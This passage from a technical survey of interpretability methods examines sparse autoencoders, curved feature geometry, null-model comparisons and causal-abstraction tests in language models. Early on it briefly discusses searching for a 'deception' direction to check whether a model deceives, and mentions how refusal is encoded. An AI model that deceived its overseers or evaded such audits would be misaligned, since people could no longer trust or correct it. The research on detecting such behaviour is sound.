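The most ambitious version of this view is the strong feature hypothesis, that a network's whole computation consists of operations on directions, each of which stands for something a person can understand. If this is true, researchers could in principle determine whether a model is safe by listing all its features and checking for dangerous ones.

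Critics of the hypothesis accept that networks store many things as directions, but doubt that this describes everything a network does. One reason is that concepts have no natural level of detail. "Dog" might be one feature, or there might be one for each breed. A large enough SAE could even give every training example its own direction, which would reconstruct the data perfectly but explain nothing. Another reason is that some useful variables have no meaning in terms of the input. For example, a network might count how often it has repeated an internal step, and someone reading the texts that activate this counter would see no pattern.

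The most important objection is that a system can behave as if it had some knowledge or goal without storing it anywhere. A chess program may choose a move because it searched many moves ahead, without any activation that represents the reason. A bacterium acts as if it aimed to reproduce, though nothing inside it represents that aim. The chess example is weaker for language models, since a single pass through one probably doesn't contain a literal search of that kind. Still, it shows why some claims depend on the hypothesis more than others. Researchers can find a direction for deception without assuming that every feature is a direction, but if they find none, they need that assumption to conclude that the model doesn't deceive.

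Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the best case for the hypothesis, or at least for the part about directions, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ feature directions. They also assume that the directions overlap little enough for the coefficients to be recoverable, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs in enough variety. They prove that no other dictionary can describe the activations with fewer than $K$ features at a time, and that any smaller dictionary needs at least $2K$ on some inputs.

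Their illustration is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents one word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, they need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have taken no more work and could describe more.

The theorem doesn't show that such features exist. It also identifies the description that needs the fewest features per activation, which may not be the one the network uses. In the example of the thousand animals, this would be the animal dictionary, which needs one feature per activation, while the attributes may need fifty. But the animal dictionary would lack the size direction that part of the network uses.

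Peng and colleagues derive testable predictions from a second theorem. An SAE that is too small, but has the right number of active features, should still find the most common true features. Features in a small SAE should therefore reappear in larger ones. SAEs trained on different texts should share the features that occur often in both, and large SAEs should contain broad features alongside narrow ones.

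They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26–59% of their features. The directions found by principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the perpendicular directions of greatest variation, mostly had no matches across datasets, and never more than 15% matched. In some cases a broad feature faded as the SAEs grew and then came back in even larger ones. This is the most impressive result, because the usual view is that features only split into finer ones as SAEs grow. But neither model generates text, and agreement between SAEs doesn't show that the network uses the shared features in its computation.

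### Circles, spheres and spokes

Sharkey and colleagues report that other studies have refuted the version of the linear representation hypothesis in which every feature is one-dimensional. Allowing a feature to occupy a flat subspace with more than one dimension fixes the definition, but does not specify how the concept is arranged within that subspace.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gave the language model Llama-3.1-8B sentences that varied mainly in a day, colour, temperature or age. The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces on which similar values lay close together. Such a shape is called a manifold. They describe an activation as a sum of positions on a few of these shapes:

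$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_{i\in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of concepts present in the input, $m_i$ is the position on shape $i$, and $f_i$ places that position in activation space. If every shape is a straight ray, the formula becomes the ordinary sum of feature directions. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from one average to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the output probabilities changed smoothly. They concluded that the curved structure influences what the model does.

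Any smooth curve through seven points has positions between them, whether or not these represent anything in the model. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether such positions do for the days of the week in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the model's activations for each day and fitted a closed curve through the seven averages. Then they moved the activation around this ring in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect later in the model. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. The low-sensitivity regions also extended outwards from the ring at each day, like spokes.

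They looked for inputs that might fill the gaps between days on the ring. If a position between Monday and Tuesday meant late on Monday, the hour in a sentence should move the activation along the ring. The hour moved it by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days lie 44° to 60° apart, and phrases like "very rainy" moved it about as far. Moving the activation along the ring also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for an event such as a train's departure. Moving it in a direction outside the ring that separates late from early changed the prediction by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved the activation along the spokes, not between them. Activations from nearly 50,000 snippets of web text ending in the name of a day formed seven clusters with little between them.

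The response also depended on the layer, and was much smoother when Gupta and colleagues moved the activation at layer 28, close to the output. Smooth steering is therefore weak evidence that the model represents a continuous quantity. Even a structure that controls behaviour may be only one of several that represent a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises this possibility for refusal, which a model may encode across many layers and components.

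This result partly supports the linear view for weekdays, because seven directions, each with a strength given by its length, are close to what an SAE assumes. A list of seven features would still leave out the days' circular order. The result also may not carry over to temperature or colour, which vary continuously, whereas there are only seven days.

The night sky is a stronger candidate for a truly curved feature. Positions between known stars clearly mean something, unlike positions between Monday and Tuesday. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) decoded a spherical map of the sky from most of the open models they tried, which had roughly 100 billion parameters. In the successful models, the map accounted for up to 65–85% of the variance, with a typical error as low as 12° to 21° on objects left out of the fitting. They also checked that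 the spherical map wasn't a by-product of a flat one. Showing that a model uses the map as a sphere would still require interventions like those on the weekday ring.

A curved feature can also pass the test for linear readability. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that three models store bracket depth, the number of brackets still open, along a curved line. Linear probes still read the depth well. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, an SAE covered this line with separate features: one for depth zero, one that rose with depth, and others that peaked at particular depths. A reader of the features' labels might wrongly conclude that the model has a separate unit for each depth.

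### Whether one dictionary is correct

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a large enough SAE would find a single correct dictionary of features. Such a dictionary must be unique and complete, and its features must not break down further. Their main experiments used eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features each.

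They first inserted single features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. If reconstruction got worse, the smaller SAE already covered that information and the insertion duplicated it. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they classified features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They treated a feature as new if its similarity to every direction in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, a threshold that roughly separated the helpful insertions from the harmful ones. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the closest direction in the SAE with 768 features had a similarity of only about 0.3.

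The larger SAE's features that weren't new replaced groups of similar features in the smaller one. Some resembled several of the smaller SAE's features, which suggested that they were combinations. Training for sparsity encourages such combinations. To describe coloured shapes, an SAE can learn three colours and three shapes and use two features per input, or it can learn all nine combinations and use one. The second option is sparser but hides that colour and shape vary separately.

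Leask and colleagues then trained a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a large SAE, instead of on activations. This "meta-SAE" had to rebuild each direction from about four of 2,304 simpler directions. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To test the parts more generally, they gave a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the matching feature from five. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

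The Einstein result is stronger evidence against a single correct dictionary than the finding that larger SAEs contain new features. Larger SAEs should contain new features if smaller ones find only the most common true features, as Peng and colleagues predict. But the meta-SAE in the Einstein experiment explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts it found leave much of a typical feature unexplained. The decomposition also doesn't show whether the network uses the whole feature or its parts. GPT-2 could build the Einstein direction out of "scientist" and "German" and still have later components that read it as a unit, as the imaginary network did with elephants. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is sensible for a practical tool, but a researcher who does it should not present the chosen features as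 the model's basic units.

### Whether the same features come back

If the activations determine the features, an SAE retrained on the same activations should find the same ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. They counted two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features in a given SAE reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With much more training, the share of these unstable features levelled off at around 8%.

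Removing stable features damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing unstable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to make up for how rarely those were active. The unstable features more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this on artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in a single plane. The SAEs divided the plane differently each time, and a given direction from it reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Bhalla and colleagues offer the related explanation that an SAE can cover a curve with separate features in many equally good ways. In either case, a feature that does not reappear may be an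 arbitrary part of a real structure, so a researcher should test the whole region rather than the single direction.

The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. It paired the features one to one and required a similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. For one common design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features matched the reference at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference. Two of the three published example pairs have the same position number in both SAEs. That is unlikely to happen by chance, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights. SAEs with different starting weights might agree even less.

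Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as a sample of the data grows, training on it eventually gives the same features as training on all the data. The proof requires, among other conditions, that the training objective have only one best set of features. If several sets are equally good, more data won't show which is right.

A feature can also turn off when only the wording of the input changes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features for each activation and set the rest to zero. As that number rose from 32 to 128, the chance that a rare feature stayed active on a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, while reconstruction improved. Rare features often score just above the cutoff, so a small change in wording pushes them below it. Some of these losses are harmless, since a feature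 for a particular word should turn off when the paraphrase drops that word.

These checks identify features that depend on chance details of training or wording. They would miss the misleading bracket-depth labels if the SAE divided the line the same way every time. Stable features do reflect something GPT-2 learned, since the stable share fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. But retraining can't show whether later layers use a particular feature.

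### A test with known features

Nobody can count how many true features an SAE has found in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues generated synthetic ones. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and built each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They trained four SAE designs, giving each the correct dictionary size and target number of active features. They scored recovery by the cosine similarity between each true direction and the closest learned one.

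| Setting | Design | Explained variance | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal frequency | TopK | not compared here | 99.9% |
| Equal frequency | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 0.67 | almost none |
| Uneven frequency | TopK | about 0.71 | 43% |
| Uneven frequency | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 0.71 | 7–9% |

In the equal-frequency setting, every feature was active 0.625% of the time. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find them all. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on the number of active features in each activation, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. BatchTopK applies its limit only across a batch, so some activations can use more features than others.

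In the uneven setting, which is closer to real SAEs, the most common features were active about 6% of the time and the rarest about three times in a million. All four designs found mainly the common features. At these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for slightly more than half of all feature activity, so an SAE can explain a lot of variance while missing almost all the features. It can also explain much of the remaining variance with wrong directions, because with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, some combination of 20 will come close to almost any activation.

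Low explained variance therefore shows that an SAE has lost much of the activation, but a claim that it has found the network's features needs evidence other than reconstruction. TopK recovered about five times as many of the right features as the other designs with the same explained variance, and SAEs with frozen random parts can also reconstruct real activations fairly well.

Korznikov and colleagues built their data by assuming the superposition hypothesis, so the experiment cannot test it. The experiment tests whether SAEs find sparse directions when the data contains nothing else. The 7–9% figure is also not an estimate for GPT-2 or any other real network, whose features may be far from random and independent. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder, which is plausible because an SAE can easily merge features that usually occur together.

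Artificial data can help researchers choose between rival hypotheses if they generate data from each one. Bhalla and colleagues built activations from known curves and surfaces in 128 dimensions. A small group of SAE directions covered each shape when the number of active features was about right, but when it was too high, each shape was spread across many redundant directions that meant little individually. To defend an SAE's features, researchers could train the same design on artificial data from each hypothesis and compare the results with those from the real network. A score that is the same on both artificial datasets can't support either hypothesis.

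## Comparing results with those from random networks and random features

Researchers can also test a method without building artificial data, by running it on a null model, a case in which the claimed structure can't exist. If the method finds the structure anyway, then finding it in the real network is not evidence that it is there.

### The dead salmon

The best-known null model is a dead salmon, which Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put in an MRI scanner for *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. The standard analyses of the time tested each voxel, a small cube of the scanned volume, separately, and some of the salmon's voxels appeared to respond to the photographs.

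A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels. If each has a one in a thousand chance of passing the test by luck, about 130 will pass even with no brain activity. Bennett and colleagues wanted to persuade researchers to correct for the number of tests. When they made the correction, no active clusters remained. *Go Figure*, a paper about images in neuroscience, criticizes how often people cite the salmon as proof that brain scans are unreliable. The salmon study's only figure shows the results before the correction, which may have encouraged this reading.

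In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) gave BERT, a language model from Google, random weights, so it had learned nothing. They ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations over all tokens in each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was favourable, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance on sentences outside its training data.

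The comparison with the salmon is slightly misleading. The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, so correcting for multiple tests removed the whole effect. A random network does contain information about its input, because it turns the same word into similar numbers each time. A probe can learn to recognise the numbers that a word like "awful" produces, and no such correction will remove that effect. The probe showed that the activations contained information about sentiment, but it would be a mistake to conclude that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

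### The test step by step

Méloux and colleagues turn the comparison into a statistical test:

1. Choose a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy on new data.
2. Choose a null model that removes the claimed structure and keeps as much else as possible.
3. Make many random versions of the null model and repeat the whole analysis on each.
4. Count how many of these versions score at least as high as the real network, and compute $p$.
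5. Report how far the real network's score exceeds the null scores, as well as $p$.

With $B$ random versions, or draws, the formula is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null scores at least as high as the real one}}{1 + B}$$

The extra 1 in the numerator and the denominator counts the real network as one of the draws. If it were just another random network, it would be equally likely to have any rank. The test is valid even with few draws, but having few limits how small $p$ can get. The minimum is about 0.048 with 20 draws and about 0.01 with 100.

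In an example with invented numbers, a researcher trains a probe to detect anger at layer 16 of the customer-email model, and it is right on 84% of new emails. Half the emails are angry, so guessing would give 50%. The researcher makes 99 copies of the network with random weights and trains a new probe on each. Their average accuracy is 79%, and one of them reaches 84%. This gives $p = (1+1)/(1+99) = 0.02$, so training the network probably affected the score. But while the original probe beats guessing by 34 percentage points, it beats the random networks' average by only 5. The other 29 points may reflect only that angry customers use words such as "unacceptable".

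Suppose the researcher had probed all 32 layers and reported layer 16 because it did best. Then the researcher must also probe all 32 layers of each random network. If 14 of the 99 random networks have at least one layer that reaches 84%, $p$ rises to 0.15, which is too high to count as evidence that training mattered. Repeating the whole analysis on each random network, including the search for the best result, automatically corrects for the number of tests.

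Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each time.

| Property | Network | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is favourable | BERT | Every layer does much better than guessing | No layer is distinguishable |
| Part of speech | BERT | Accuracy peaks in the middle layers | Only the middle layers do better, and by much less |
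| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160m | Even the input layer does far better than guessing | The final layers do clearly better |

Despite the sentiment result, BERT may represent some sentiment beyond that of individual words. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a test can miss a real difference. The part-of-speech test only shows where training added grammatical information. Much of that information is available from the words themselves and survives random layers, so most layers may contain it even where the test finds no gain from training.

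For the place names, Méloux and colleagues randomised only the layers after the embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network first assigns to tokens. A linear probe on the trained embeddings explained about 45% of the variance in location. It explained about 38% after the random layers, and slightly more after the trained layers than on the embeddings. A claim that Pythia's layers build a map of the world should rest on that small improvement, because most of the map is already in the embeddings. The embeddings are also a product of training, so comparing them with random embeddings would test a different claim.

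### What each null model rules out

| Null model | What it keeps | What a clear difference rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Architecture, inputs and labels | The score comes only from the input and the architecture | The network may have learned something other than the claimed structure |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The method is flexible enough to fit any labels | The information may come straight from the input |
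| Random directions | The trained network, its activations and the size of the edit | Any direction would have worked equally well | A direction fitted to meaningless labels might also work |

The same result can pass a comparison with one of these null models and fail a comparison with another. The probe on the random BERT would pass a test with shuffled labels, because favourable reviews contain different words from hostile ones, and it fails only when compared with other random networks. Conversely, Eftekharizadeh's fitted direction beat a random direction but did not beat one fitted to scrambled labels.

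A null model is useless if it leaves unchanged everything the method depends on. Méloux and colleagues suggest rotating the activations randomly, which requires no retraining. Rotation changes what each number in the activation means, so it is a good test of a claim about a single neuron. But an ordinary linear probe can undo the rotation by rotating its weights, so it would score the same with or without the rotation.

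### Saliency maps that ignored the network

This problem appeared in image recognition before it appeared in language models. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's prediction. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, working back from the output towards the input, and observed how the maps changed.

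Maps from plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, changed as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. These maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no classifier.

In the maps from two other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so the outline can remain visible whatever the gradient is. A person looking at the maps could easily have missed that the classifier no longer worked. But the signs in the maps, which mark whether each pixel counts for or against the prediction, stopped matching the original almost as soon as randomisation began.

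Adebayo and colleagues also trained classifiers on images with shuffled labels. The classifiers memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten digit, guided backpropagation still marked most of the strokes as evidence for the prediction. If a doctor got the same map from a model trained on correct diagnoses and one trained on shuffled diagnoses, the doctor could not use it to learn how a scan relates to a disease.

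*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a saliency method passes a comparison with a random network depends on the test images. When images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. When an image contains only one object, an accurate map and an uninformative one may both outline it, which would explain why the earlier test was so hard to pass. Such a test should therefore use inputs on which accurate and uninformative maps would look different.

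### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of the same models. For two of these versions, they drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, replacing the trained embeddings in one version and keeping them in the other. A third version used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained models new random numbers for every token, so a repeated word gave the model different input each time.

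To score the features, they had a language model read texts that activated a feature and write a description of it. A model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in other texts had activated the feature. In the largest model, features from the trained and random networks got similar scores, while those from the control scored close to chance. The random networks did worse in the smallest models, which agrees with earlier work on one-layer networks. Reconstruction scores also did not reliably distinguish trained from random networks.

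One defence of SAEs is that a random network still preserves the structure of its input, so an SAE is right to find structure there. A short calculation supports this. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of directions, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, with the directions as the columns of $D$ and their coefficients in $\mathbf{z}$. A random layer that multiplies by $W$ produces

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z}$$

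The directions have changed, but the coefficients are the same, so they are just as sparse. Real networks also contain non-linear steps. In Heap and colleagues' toy experiments, these steps made even unstructured inputs look somewhat sparse. Heap and colleagues did not determine which of the two effects matters more in language models.

This defence holds for the SAE itself. It doesn't help a researcher who uses the same score to claim that a network has learned certain concepts, because the score is similar for a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may capture more in a trained network than in a random one, and conclude only that the average score doesn't show it.

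Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models this spread grew from layer to layer, while in the random ones it stayed low because most features responded to only one or a few tokens. A description of such a feature, such as "the word *bank*", is easy to write and check, which may explain the high scores. But a wide spread alone doesn't show that a feature is meaningful, since features in the noise control had a wide spread too. Researchers need features that respond to many different tokens and also have descriptions that predict when they are active.

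### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the network. To find out whether the usual scores would expose an SAE that had missed most of the true features, as on their artificial data, they trained SAEs on ordinary language models while holding some of the SAE's own parts at or near random values. There were three baselines:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the directions are random and never change. Training can only adjust when each one is active.
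- In the Frozen Encoder, the weights that determine what activates each feature are random and never change. Training can adjust the activation thresholds and the directions.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, each direction starts out random and can move, but its cosine similarity to its starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

The experiments used layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The SAEs had 73,728 features for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama, and were trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives results for the BatchTopK design at layer 12 of Gemma, averaged over three runs with about 160 active features.

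| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant feature, for instance to tell positive reviews from negative ones. To test editing, the researcher copies feature values from one word to another. Copying selected values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The editing score is the average of success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others unchanged.

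Korznikov and colleagues also measured interpretability by having one language model describe each of 200 features and another use the descriptions to predict which texts would activate them. The Soft-Frozen Decoder did almost as well as the trained SAE, and some of its features had abstract descriptions, such as expressions about future events and deadlines. The Frozen Encoder did much worse, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

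The baselines came surprisingly close to trained SAEs, but the paper's summary overstates this by saying they match. It cites baseline scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single baseline achieved all three scores, since the probing score comes from the Frozen Decoder and the editing score from the Soft-Frozen Decoder. Across both models and two SAE designs, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs each, the tests probably missed some real differences.

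The editing scores also need a baseline. An edit that did nothing would always fail to change the country and always preserve the language, for an average score of about 0.5. The Frozen Decoder's 0.55 is therefore barely better than making no edit, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is a substantial improvement. In Llama, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance and performed exactly at chance in probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing against the trained SAE's 0.527, so the editing test can hardly distinguish a good SAE from a useless one at that layer.

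Chance is also 0.5 for probing, but the frozen SAEs do much better than that. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of features, a few will separate positive from negative reviews by luck, and the test uses the best one. The activations come from trained models, so they contain information about sentiment that a random direction can pick up.

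#### Whether the softest baseline is random enough

Of the three baselines, the Soft-Frozen Decoder best supports the paper's case, but it also learns the most. Its encoder is fully trained, and each decoder direction can turn by up to 37° from its random starting position. Korznikov and colleagues argue that this is very little in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where the chance that a given true feature lies within 37° of any starting direction is below one in $10^{315}$.

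That calculation rules out an exact match but not a partial one. A direction that starts out perpendicular to a feature can turn towards it until their similarity is 0.6 and still stay within the limit, compared with a typical similarity of about 0.02 between two random directions in this space. The Soft-Frozen Decoder can therefore learn a lot about the true features, so its good scores don't show that random directions are enough.

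A stricter limit answers part of this objection. Korznikov and colleagues required each direction to keep a similarity of at least 0.95 to its starting point, so it could reach a similarity of only about 0.3 to a feature perpendicular to that point. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. They also found that an ordinary SAE got most of its explained variance in the first 5% of training, when most of its directions were still close to their starting points.

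The Soft-Frozen Decoder is therefore better read as a measure of how little the directions need to be learned for an SAE to score well than as a true null model, because the structure researchers are looking for could be partly present in it. Anyone who proposes a new SAE design can compare it with all three baselines, each of which takes about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor. Korznikov and colleagues recommend using the same data and settings, repeating the runs where possible, and reporting the gap on each measure separately instead of a single pass or fail.

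### Testing the score with random concepts

A researcher can also test the score itself by applying it to an explanation known to be bad. Kumar and Ahuja did this in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* for explanations of an image classifier's last layer. Such an explanation consists of concepts, which are directions in activation space, and a number for each concept's importance to each class. A researcher scores the explanation's faithfulness by using it to predict the classifier's output and measuring the error.

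Kumar and Ahuja compared three explanations whose order of quality they knew in advance. The best was perfect because it used the classifier's own weights. The second had the right concepts but random importances, and the worst was completely random. They measured how often the output predicted from each explanation had the same top class as the classifier's output.

| Scoring method | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
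|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| ConceptSHAP | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| Kumar and Ahuja's method | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

ICE's score doesn't depend on the importances, so it can't reveal that they are wrong. ConceptSHAP's score is far higher for random concepts than for perfect ones. ConceptSHAP trains an additional network with about a million parameters to turn the concepts back into activations, so a high score may reflect what that network learned rather than what the explanation contains.

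Kumar and Ahuja's own method adds up the concepts, each multiplied by its importance. Even with this method, agreement on the top class barely dropped when the importances were random. The effect was obvious only when they compared the scores for all classes, where the rank correlation with the classifier fell from 1 to 0.13. Their method works only for the last layer, whose output is a weighted sum. But researchers can check any score the same way, by randomising one part of an explanation at a time. If the score stays the same, it provides no evidence about that part.

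### Why passing is a low bar

Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with a random network a very low bar. Passing it shows that the score depends on something the network learned, but not necessarily on the structure that the explanation describes, because a trained network differs from a random one in many other ways.

The ring of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, would almost certainly pass a comparison with random networks, because random weights don't encode the order of the days. But Gupta and colleagues found that the positions between the days don't represent times of day. In the invented anger example, the probe could likewise outperform all 99 random networks by detecting customers who are about to cancel rather than anger.

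Méloux and colleagues suggest using harder null models, including networks from partway through training and controls that preserve the network's ability to do the task. If an explanation is meant to account for a skill that appears late in training, a network from just before that point is a much better comparison than one with random weights, because it has already learned a lot about language. The scale of the weights can also matter. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, random networks with weights scaled like the trained ones resembled the trained network more closely than untrained Pythia did. A researcher who used only untrained Pythia might have mistaken a difference in scale for evidence of learned features.

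A researcher can use interventions to separate anger from the risk of cancellation by changing one and holding the other fixed. Interventions need null models too, because a flexible enough alignment map can match even a random network to an algorithm.

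## Testing explanations by intervening on the network

A probe can read a property that the network never uses. In *Parasite Features*, for example, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) take a language model that correctly chooses singular or plural verbs and add one neuron to a middle layer. The neuron is +1 if the subject of the sentence is feminine and −1 if it is masculine. A probe on that layer can now read gender perfectly, but the model's output is unchanged because the neuron has no outgoing connections.

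Even without such added neurons, a real network's activations contain a lot of information that a given task doesn't need. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this for transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2 and most other language models. With random weights, a transformer gives different inputs different activations at every layer, with probability 1. A powerful enough probe could therefore read any property of the input at any layer, even if the network had learned nothing.

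To find out whether a network uses gender to choose the verb, a researcher has to change the gender information and see whether the verb changes. This is easy with the added neuron, and switching it from −1 to +1 does not change the verb. In a real network, the researcher must first find which part of the activation holds that information, and can get this wrong.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

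Causal abstraction checks whether changes inside a network have the same effects as changes to the variables of a proposed algorithm. For the indirect-object task, Sutter and colleagues used an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order of the names. "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" has the order ABBA, so the answer is the first name, Mary. "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave a ball to" has the order ABAB, so the answer is the second name, Tom.

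The test works as follows:

1. Choose the variable to test, a layer of the network, and how many numbers at that layer should hold the variable.
2. Learn an alignment map $\phi$, which converts the layer's activation into another list of the same length. The chosen numbers in the new list should hold the variable's value. The map must be reversible, so that the researcher can convert the list back.
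3. Run the network on two inputs, the base and the source. In the base's converted list, replace the chosen numbers with those from the source. Convert the result back and let the network finish its run.
4. Make the same change in the algorithm, by running it on the base with the variable's value from the source.
5. Repeat this on many pairs of inputs that played no part in learning the map, and count how often the network and the algorithm give the same output.

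If $V$ stands for the chosen numbers, the activation after the swap is

$$\mathbf{h}' = \phi^{-1}\big(\phi(\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}})_V,\ \phi(\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}})_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

Suppose the Mary sentence is the base and the Anna sentence is the source. The swap changes the order from ABBA to ABAB, so the algorithm now outputs "John". If the network also outputs "John", the pair counts as a match. The network can't have copied the name from the source, which doesn't contain it.

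Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs that match. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) says that at 100% accuracy, the algorithm is a faithful explanation of how the network behaves under the interventions the researcher performed. It adds that scores this high are uncommon in practice.

The score depends heavily on the map. If the map leaves the activation unchanged, the swap replaces the values of individual neurons, as in ordinary activation patching. Distributed alignment search instead learns a rotation. After the rotation, each number in the converted list measures the activation along some direction, so the variable can be represented by any direction or linear subspace. The search starts from a random rotation and keeps the network's weights fixed. It performs swaps on training pairs and adjusts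 the rotation to raise the probability that the network gives to the algorithm's answer.

This procedure selects a rotation by how well it makes swaps work, whether or not the network uses the chosen direction in ordinary runs. It also assumes the linear representation hypothesis, so a researcher who suspects that a concept lies on a curve has good reason to try a more flexible map.

### Why an unrestricted map can match anything

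In their 2025 paper, Sutter and colleagues prove that if there is no limit on the map, a network that solves a task perfectly matches any algorithm for that task. Two algorithms that contradict each other about the intermediate steps would both score 100%. The theorem has five assumptions:

- It is possible to number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text.
- No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
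- At every layer, there is some activation that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the right answer on ordinary inputs.

Most of these assumptions are mild. The assumption about outputs can fail in a language model whose last layer is so narrow that some tokens can never be the most likely output, but this seems to be rare in practice.

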